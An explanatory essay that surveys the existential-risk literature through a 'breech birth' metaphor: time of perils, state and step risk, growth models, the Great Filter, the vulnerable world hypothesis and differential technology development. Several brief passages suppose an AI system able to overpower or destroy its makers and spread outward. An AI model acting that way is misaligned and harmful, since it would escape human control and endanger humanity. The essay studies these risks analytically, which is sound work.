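# Human extinction as a "breech birth": how a transition of civilisation could fail, and what the existential-risk literature says

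## What does it mean to compare human extinction to a breech birth?

The breech-birth comparison describes the period in which a species gains enough technological power to destroy itself. It treats that period as a birth that could be fatal even if what lies beyond it is good. Writers outside existential-risk research, many of them spiritual or countercultural, have described the period as a birth, but "breech birth" is not an established term in the existential-risk literature. Philosophers and scientists have built that field over the past quarter-century, and much of their work concerns the same period. They study the risk of human extinction (the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*) and of other disasters that would permanently destroy most of what humanity could become.

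In a breech presentation, the baby lies with its buttocks or feet, rather than its head, towards the birth canal. About 3 to 4 per cent of women at full term carry a baby in this position. Normally the head, the largest and least compressible part, comes out first and opens the way for the rest. In a breech birth it comes last and can get stuck after the body is out, while pressure on the umbilical cord cuts off the baby's oxygen. The baby is usually healthy before the birth. A midwife or doctor can often detect the position by feeling the mother's abdomen, confirm it with an ultrasound scan, and try to turn the baby by hand from outside from about the thirty-sixth week. If the baby will not turn, a caesarean section avoids a vaginal birth, though a skilled attendant can deliver some breech babies vaginally. Breech presentation is much more serious where clinics lack the equipment for either.

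Comparing a transition of civilisation to a breech birth involves three claims. The first is that the change to advanced technology may be unavoidable, as delivery is once a pregnancy has reached term. The second is that the danger lies in the order and manner of the change, because some powers could arrive before the means to make them safe. The third is that preparation affects the outcome. A person could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that the order matters a great deal but denying that the change has to come.

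### The birth image

Most versions of the broader birth metaphor are more optimistic than this. One example is *The Birth of a New Humanity* (1992), a question-and-answer session with Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs. A listener asked how McKenna reconciled his plea to consume less with his talk of humanity leaving the birth canal for a new reality. McKenna replied that the birth "is going to happen" and that political activists are its midwives, who can make it smoother and less painful. He advised people to act as though the salvation of the Earth depended on them, and to feel as though it would unfold by itself.

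McKenna's confidence came from a theory of history. He argued that complexity has grown since the beginning of the universe, with each advance coming faster than the one before. He saw no reason for the acceleration to stop, so he concluded that history must soon end in something new, which would start to become visible in about ten years. More than thirty years later, there is no agreement that anyone has seen it. A larger problem is that an accelerating process can end in ruin as easily as in a new humanity. McKenna partly conceded this. He said technology had become too powerful for the planet's ecosystem, so humanity must either move elsewhere or be wiped out by epidemic disease or climatic upheaval. In another essay, *New Maps of Hyperspace*, he refers to an ever-present possibility of "aborting the species' transformation".

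The American futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard gave the image its best-known form. In Awakin's *Planetary Birth*, a passage of hers on a website of readings for reflection, she writes that a baby will die if it stays in the womb when its time has come. She treats overpopulation, pollution and dwindling resources as the pains that force a growing species out. She compares humanity to a mother who knows nothing of birth and thinks she is dying, because nobody has ever watched another planet go through the process. Hubbard believes people can follow a "gentle path" through the transition if they consciously cooperate, but will destroy themselves if they don't reform their patterns of conflict and consumption. Great Transition Stories' *Planetary Birth*, a retelling on a site that collects narratives of social change, leaves out much of this doubt. It presents the birth as already under way, and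 leaves open only how consciously people will take part and how much needless suffering their resistance will cause.

The American essayist Charles Eisenstein takes failure more seriously. In *The Gaian Birthing* (2016), he writes that if the planet were to perish, he would count the result as a stillbirth, even if humans had by then planted colonies in space. He calls the possibility "quite real". The breech image improves on related birth images only in that it identifies a cause of failure, which an attendant can look for in advance, while "stillbirth" describes only the outcome.

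Eisenstein also gives the clearest argument that the change is unavoidable. In *The Ascent of Humanity*, which contains the stillbirth chapter, he reasons that a civilisation built to grow must either die or transform itself, like a fetus growing in a finite womb. His later essay, *Time to Push*, weakens this argument considerably by granting that the Earth could accommodate human expansion long into the future if people lost their remaining scruples about destroying what is beautiful and alive. He now attributes the pressure to a spreading sense of futility, which he traces to 1917 and the slaughter of the First World War. But futility doesn't confine people as a womb confines a fetus, and it can last for generations without forcing any change. Eisenstein acknowledges that he can support his claim that humanity is going somewhere with "only metaphor, faith" and an appeal to the reader's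 intuition, and he doesn't guarantee a live birth.

### Adolescence and the precipice

Writers also use two other images for this transition, one of which is adolescence. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a technological adolescence that a civilisation has to survive without destroying itself, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase for his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. An adolescent has an adult's strength before an adult's judgement, so the danger is recklessness. The image is still fairly hopeful, since most adolescents survive and mature with time. However, they also usually have adults around them, which humanity does not. Eisenstein, who uses this image as well, thinks that people in modern societies remain stuck in adolescence because they lack wise elders and coming-of-age ceremonies, and that today's crises will have to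 serve as the ceremony.

In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares human history to a journey through a wilderness rather than to a birth. With the first atomic bomb, in the mid-twentieth century, the travellers came through a high mountain pass and found that the only way onward was a crumbling ledge along a cliff. If they fall, they lose everything, and they do not know how likely they are to fall. Ord calls this ledge the precipice and believes it is more dangerous than any ground humanity has crossed before.

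On Ord's ledge, the outcome depends on how carefully the travellers walk, because there is no natural course, as there is in birth, that would normally bring them to safety. Ord makes this point when he says that humanity's future is almost entirely within its own control. He also expects the transition to lead somewhere different. Hubbard and Eisenstein expect a new kind of collective being, whereas Ord expects "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low, followed by a "long reflection" in which people take as much time as they need to decide what sort of future they want. A midwife has no comparable say over the child she delivers.

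### What would count as failure

Stillbirth is the most obvious way for a birth to go wrong, but a child can also survive with lasting brain damage from lack of oxygen, and a terrible labour can end in full recovery. The literature on existential risk draws similar distinctions, but its terms overlap and writers do not always keep them apart. For example, *Extinction of the human species*, a paper on the likelihood and possible causes of extinction, introduces existential risk as one of two closely related terms common in scholarship on the subject.

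| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The death of every member of *Homo sapiens* | A pathogen leaves no survivors on any continent or island |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | Survivors live on in an environment so damaged that nobody can ever rebuild civilisation |
| Global catastrophe | A disaster that does severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers | The influenza pandemic of 1918 |
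| Civilisational collapse | The loss, across the world, of the institutions and technology that complex society needs; it may or may not be permanent | A large nuclear war ends central government, electricity and industrial farming everywhere, and survivors rebuild over several centuries |
| Lock-in | A state of the world, good or bad, that those who live in it can no longer change | A totalitarian world government makes itself impossible to remove |

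Existential risk is the risk of anything in the second row. The example in that row is what Ord calls a "world in ruins", and the example of lock-in is his "world in chains". He groups both with extinction because in all three cases the range of possible futures permanently shrinks to a few bad ones. The world in chains shows that an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. A collapse could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors managed to rebuild. Lock-in need not be bad, since it would also include a world where nobody could ever reintroduce slavery.

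These definitions require the loss to be permanent, and not everyone accepts that requirement. In the founding definition, from 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". Bostrom puts disasters that cause suffering on a planetary scale, but that humanity survives, in a separate class called global endurable risks. The objection is fair as a warning that a category that excludes history's worst events can make them look minor, but it does not show that the distinction is false. Whether people can recover from a disaster is a question of fact, and a reader can think the answer important without thinking that endurable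 disasters matter little.

Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to human beings, so the death of every human might not qualify if intelligent machines carried on.

### How far the analogy holds

Obstetricians know that 3 to 4 per cent of babies at term are in the breech position because they have counted a very large number of births. William Smellie published a drawing of one form of breech presentation in 1754, and by 1901 Herbert Spencer, a professor of obstetrics in London, was urging doctors to check for the position during pregnancy and turn the baby before labour. Doctors could learn from the births that went wrong because they survived to study them. The transition to advanced technology has happened at most once, on one planet, and is not over. It has no base rate, so anyone estimating the probability of failure needs a source other than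 the analogy.

Labour has recognisable stages, and a midwife can tell it from a haemorrhage, but a transition of civilisation has no normal course against which to judge the present. Writers who describe history as a birth disagree about how far it has got. Hubbard, in the passage that Awakin published, places humanity "just post-birth". Eisenstein, in his later essay, borrows a four-stage scheme from the psychiatrist Stanislav Grof and thinks that the cervix has opened and the struggle down the canal is beginning. Worsening crises fit either reading, but they also fit the possibility that civilisation is dying, and the comparison gives no way to tell these cases apart.

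Great Transition Stories interprets economic instability and ecological breakdown as contractions, and encourages its readers to surrender to a greater wisdom and push when it is time to push. That may be sensible advice if the baby is lying head first, but it could be fatal for a breech baby, because the first task is to find out how the baby is lying. A reader who takes the breech comparison seriously will therefore want to inspect particular technologies and safeguards, and won't be reassured by pain alone.

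The metaphor also needs a midwife, someone outside the birth who has seen others, and it is hard to say who that could be. Eisenstein admits that the metaphor is inconsistent here, because the mother is both nature and culture, and people are the baby, the mother and the midwife at once. The nearest thing to a caesarean he can think of is a rescue by kindly extraterrestrials. Writers also disagree about what the child is. McKenna hoped for release from the planet and the body, Hubbard for humankind as a single organism, and Ord for lasting safety and time to think. Without some agreement on what the birth is supposed to produce, nobody can say when it is over or whether it went well. If the child is an AI and humanity is only the midwife, the birth could succeed even if no humans survived it.

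The weakest part of the comparison is probably its implication that the transition is inevitable. A fetus cannot decide to stop growing, whereas governments and companies can delay a technology, restrict it or decline to build it, even if rivalry makes this difficult. The claim about order is stronger because it does not depend on the metaphor. Technologies arrive in some sequence, which people can partly influence, and they can ask whether the means of controlling any dangerous technology will exist by the time it does.

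## Why might the passage to advanced technology be more dangerous than what comes before or after it?

For most of the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, only nature could have wiped it out. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts this natural risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. Even a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century would therefore make the present far more dangerous than the past. It is harder to establish whether the present is also more dangerous than the future. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

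### Power without prudence

The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and, almost at once, build devices that can alter their world. Some of these civilisations agree on limits and survive their time of perils, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had become more powerful without becoming wise enough to handle that power, and would destroy itself if it continued this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present "the hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

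Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at roughly one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of avoiding one for five centuries, a 16 per cent chance for ten and less than a 3 per cent chance for twenty. Ord argues that the dangerous period must therefore be short compared with the history of the species, because either people will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will eventually happen.

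This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that one of two outcomes will happen, and gives no reason to expect the better one. The premise about power even counts against the better outcome, because future technology will probably be more powerful than today's. Anyone who believes in a time of perils also has to explain why the risk will fall.

### State risk and step risk

The danger of the passage also depends on how long it takes, though a shorter passage is not always safer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from step risk, which comes with making a particular change and ends once the change is made. Nuclear deterrence carries state risk, because each year that missiles stand ready adds another chance of war. Switching on the first AI system able to overpower its makers would carry step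 risk. Bostrom compares step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

Humanity survives only if it gets through every step and every year in between, so the chances multiply:

survival = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × exp(−H)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances of catastrophe at each step, given that humanity has survived until then. H is the total state risk, which is the sum of the yearly risks. The exponential function, exp, appears because small yearly chances of disaster compound.

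Suppose the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years and the passage includes one step with a risk of 5 per cent. H is then 0.1, exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, and the chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.905, or about 86.0 per cent. If people hurry, and this halves the time to 50 years but doubles the step risk to 10 per cent, the chance of survival becomes 0.90 × 0.951, or about 85.6 per cent. Hurrying makes almost no difference here because the step risk it adds is about equal to the state risk it removes.

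Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. If the state risk were 0.2 per cent a year, hurrying would raise the chance of survival from 77.8 to 81.4 per cent. Delay also prolongs exposure to the state risk. In the original example, waiting another 50 years would raise the chance of survival only to 86.1 per cent, even if people used the time to remove the step risk entirely.

Over very long periods, state risk matters most. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk must keep falling fast enough for its sum over time, H, to stay finite. If t is the number of years from now, a risk that shrinks in proportion to 1/t² falls fast enough, but one that shrinks in proportion to 1/t still adds up without limit.

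### Does faster growth make the passage safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this way of adding up risk to study economic growth. They start with state risk alone, and suppose that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, which rises through the same levels whatever its speed. Faster progress then lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each level. People living through the acceleration might well believe the opposite, because if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one, reaching them sooner raises the risk in the years just ahead.

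The same model also gives a reason not to halt technological progress. If technology stood still for ever, the yearly risk would stay above zero, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be much lower than it is today, but the survivors would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the hazards of new biotechnology again.

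However, this result depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which a dangerous technology speeds up while laws and other protections improve at their own pace. Suppose these protections divide the yearly risk by a factor that grows with the square of the time elapsed. If the dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The second case resembles a breech birth because the technology arrives too fast for the protections to make it safe.

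Nothing in the simple model makes risk fall, either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. A poor society gives up little because it badly needs the extra consumption, but as it grows richer it gives up more, since further consumption adds less to its wellbeing and it has more to lose. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that some economists have proposed for income and pollution.

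How fast the risk falls depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become, and the planner cuts risk fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no ceiling, the planner keeps accepting some danger in return for growth, and a catastrophe eventually happens. Economists commonly estimate that γ is above 1.

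In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 and today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. The yearly risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the pattern easy to see, so these figures are illustrations of how the model works, not predictions. An earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, was less hopeful in one respect. He warned that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if risk rose steeply with the scale of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

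Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, makes the effect of growth much less clear. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster however soon it follows the last, as in Russian roulette, speed has no effect on the total risk, and only stopping before the dangerous technologies would reduce it. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, acceleration raises the total risk. A planner who responds well can widen the range of cases in which acceleration helps, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model this is partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments. That assumption is reasonable for a system that checks sewage for new pathogens, which works however many laboratories are taking risks, but less so for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

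In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Such technology does exist, so stopping growth would not make the world safe. But the result concerns growth across the whole economy, and doesn't support rushing one especially dangerous technology. It isn't an argument against regulation either, because the models' planner reduces risk mainly by regulating severely once society is rich enough. The models don't establish whether real governments will behave like the planner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their conclusion.

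### How much risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the rate of growth that makes survival most likely.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, a figure he says he made up as an illustration. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, during which consumption would rise 55-fold and there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is still 1 but the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all. If the risk stays at 1 per cent but γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would have reached about 4 per cent.

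In his second model, the decision to adopt AI is a single step, after which the risk is over. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept in three cases. In the last case, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10 per cent a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
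|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk of extinction, because people who are already fairly rich gain little from consuming more. Longer life justifies much more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so Jones can weigh one directly against the other.

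Jones leaves out some reasons for caution. His model omits the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. But he also leaves out existing dangers that AI might remove, so refusing the technology carries no existential risk in his model. If the world without AI is already dangerous, a society that wants to survive might accept more risk than the table suggests.

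### Will the risk fall?

Whether the risk falls matters for ethics as well as forecasting. Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Some philosophers conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than almost anything else people could do. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high risk weakens this conclusion unless the risk later falls.

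He first assumes that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is then 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these chances together gives an expected future of (1 − r)/r centuries, which is five centuries if r is one in six and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people halve this century's risk but leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The expected gain is worth half a century of human existence, whatever the initial risk. Even removing all risk for a hundred years would gain only one century, because the old danger would return afterwards. More generous assumptions do not help much if the risk is high. For example, if the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

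A time of perils changes the result only if it is short and what follows is very safe. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01 per cent. But if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries before the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, the same cut is worth only 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, about a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

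Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost because of the benefits to people alive today. He objects to the much larger claim about the distant future, which depends on a fall in risk that needs to be explained.

Settling other planets is one possible reason the danger would later fall, and Sagan favoured it. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. However, people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about human-made dangers, and a Martian colony would offer little protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel on a spacecraft. Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but Thorstad points out that humanity is unlikely to establish any until many millennia from now. That is too late to end a time of perils within a few centuries.

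Ord puts more hope in wiser institutions. He thinks humanity as a whole could become more prudent, patient and united, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad finds this too vague, and uses a rough calculation to test how much unity would help. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population already has reason to care about 5 per cent of the people at risk. A world government would care about all of them, which is at most a twentyfold increase, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. The calculation is not decisive, because risk need not fall in proportion to concern, and an agreement between rivals could remove a danger that none of them could remove alone. Still, nobody has shown that better institutions would reduce the risk to the very low level the hypothesis requires.

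The Kuznets curve could provide a third explanation, based on economic growth. Thorstad criticised the 2020 version of the argument for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. The later model avoids this problem by making the yearly risk depend directly on technology. Two of his other doubts remain. Real societies often spend too little on safety, particularly when each country can leave the cost to others, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also push one towards it.

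The last candidate explanation is aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend. Bostrom has suggested that such a system could help a single authority manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises more questions about AI than one paper could settle, which leaves his case against the time of perils incomplete. If the argument works, it could explain a large and rapid fall in risk, which the other explanations struggle to do. But people would first have to survive building the AI. An authority strong enough to suppress every danger forever might also bring about a lock-in.

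### Is the silence of the sky a warning?

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, so there is no record of how often this passage ends badly elsewhere. In his 1998 essay *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this silence is itself evidence. The universe contains so many stars, he reasoned, that some civilisation should already have spread visibly among them. Since none seems to have done so, at least one step between lifeless matter and a lasting, expanding civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. Hanson called this step the Great Filter. It may lie in humanity's past, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, or it may lie ahead, in which case civilisations like this one usually fail. On his reasoning, finding that life had arisen independently elsewhere would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

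Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord gave an answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They objected to the usual way of estimating the number of civilisations, which multiplies single best guesses for each step. In one of their illustrations, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and each star must pass nine steps to produce a civilisation. The chance of passing each step is unknown but lies between 0 and 20 per cent. If every step has the average chance of 10 per cent, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if each chance can fall anywhere in its range, about one galaxy in five is empty, because a few very low chances make the combined chance tiny.

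Scientists' uncertainty is much wider than this, especially about how easily life begins. After accounting for that uncertainty and for the lack of any visible sign of other civilisations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that humanity is alone in its galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. If civilisations are that rare, we can explain the silence without supposing that they usually destroy themselves. The silence is therefore weak evidence of a filter ahead, though it does not rule one out. It is particularly poor evidence about hostile AI, because a system that destroyed its makers and then spread between the stars would probably be as visible as they would have been.

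### Does humanity have to reach technological maturity?

Most writers on the time of perils assume that a good future comes after the transition to advanced technology. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this builds a contested ideal into the study of risk. They mainly criticise a later classification by Bostrom, which treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines technological maturity as a level of technology that brings economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. On this classification, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

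Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree with this ideal, which they trace to three views they regard as uncommon: that humans should be free to become, or give way to, enhanced beings; that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing; and that effects on the distant future should usually decide what people do now. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the view about total wellbeing. They accept that a survey can't settle an ethical question, but worry that a small group with unusual values could choose risks on behalf of everyone else.

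One possible reply is that Ord leaves the choice of future to the long reflection. He also bases his concern on several moral traditions, including duties to past generations and the virtue of prudence. Cremer and Kemp respond that people cannot identify threats to their potential without some idea of what that potential is, so they cannot put off the question until they are safe. They are right that Ord's approach is not neutral, since he must already judge which futures would be dystopias. But they also accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction and some other terrible futures, and the case for getting through the time of perils depends on little more than that.

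Another defence is that technology is necessary for survival, whatever people value. Bostrom wrote that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential risk without technology, but this follows partly from his definition, which counts failing to develop a technological civilisation as an existential disaster. A better argument is that natural hazards would eventually destroy a species that could not defend itself. That is true, but the danger is not urgent. If the natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, a society facing no other danger could expect to last at least 870,000 years.

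Cremer and Kemp also think that the field gives up too easily on stopping dangerous technologies. They mention weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses and seems to have curtailed further research. This case shows that governments don't have to build everything they can, though it doesn't show that they could restrain a technology of far greater military or commercial value. A world that stopped developing new weapons but kept its nuclear arsenals would still accumulate state risk, so a technological plateau would be much safer if governments also disarmed.

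## What follows if dangerous technologies arrive before the means to manage them?

The closest counterpart in the literature to a badly placed baby is a technology that arrives before anyone can control it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines how such a technology could devastate civilisation even if almost nobody wanted it to. Other writers have asked whether people can change the order in which technologies arrive. That question became practical in 2026, when the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower progress and the White House refused.

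### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

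Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. Finally, the motives of people and governments vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

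Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. It is hard to test, because any number of beneficial inventions could still be followed by a devastating one. The more useful part of his paper describes four types of ways an invention could do so much damage.

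Bostrom calls the first "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Once millions of people could destroy a city, some of them would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if it does more harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to produce a pathogen that could kill billions, only one such group would have to succeed.

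In a "safe first strike" scenario, the danger is that a few powerful states have a strong incentive to attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that fired first might have escaped serious damage, and the fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war.

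Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario requires no powerful actor. He imagines a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or factory would do much harm, but each would have a reason to keep emitting, and together they would ruin civilisation.

The last type is an accident that would happen even if people were well coordinated. Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into a different form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

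### Would surveillance make the world safe?

Bostrom considers four responses. He rejects a complete halt to technological development because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from attempts to change people's motives. A campaign that halved the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would prevent a disaster only if the number needed to cause it lay between the old total and the new one. If that number could be anything from one person to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of this is about 6 per cent.

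That leaves much stronger policing within countries and much stronger government between them. Bostrom illustrates what such policing could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones round the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

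One drawback of surveillance is that it would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss at least eight. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each day, officers would face about 8 million daily false alarms.

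A more serious objection is that a state able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, so his remedy might prevent a recoverable disaster at the risk of permanent tyranny. Surveillance of citizens also does nothing to restrain the states that carry it out. Bostrom accepts this and so adds global governance, but a world government strong enough to overrule every state might also become impossible to remove.

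In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the surveillance would also have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon, so people would have to give up their privacy because of a danger nobody could yet demonstrate. His narrower proposals would deal with only some black balls, but they are much easier to defend because they don't require a government to watch everybody. Governments could license some kinds of biological work, check the background of staff in certain laboratories, and let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of allowing anybody to buy the machines.

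### Changing the order of arrival

People may also be able to influence which technologies come first. In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other hazards, an approach now called differential technology development. The order can matter even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can. A vaccine, for example, is far more useful before an epidemic than after it.

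Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to an early precedent for this idea in the followers of Mo Zi, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours during China's Warring States period. They also developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression pointless.

*Differential technology development* (2022), a paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink with Sandberg and others, turns the principle into a method for governments and funders. It starts from climate policy, where the early development of low-emission energy reduces the harm that fossil fuels would otherwise do. It then separates technologies that increase a particular risk from three kinds that reduce it. Research on dangerous viruses can illustrate the difference:

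| Kind of technology | Effect on the risk | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates the danger or makes it worse | A technique that makes a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | A modified virus that cannot survive outside the laboratory |
| Defensive | Limits the harm, whoever causes it | A vaccine, or a system that detects outbreaks early |
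| Substitute | Gives a similar benefit with less risk | A way to answer the same scientific question without a live virus |

Safety technology protects only if the people doing the risky work choose to use it, whereas defensive technology also protects against those who don't. Sandbrink and colleagues present the method as an addition to other ways of governing innovation.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for a related approach he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving any central authority power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. His proposal is a direct alternative to the Panopticon. But Buterin doesn't think defence will always be ready in time. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that, as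 a last resort against very powerful AI, governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

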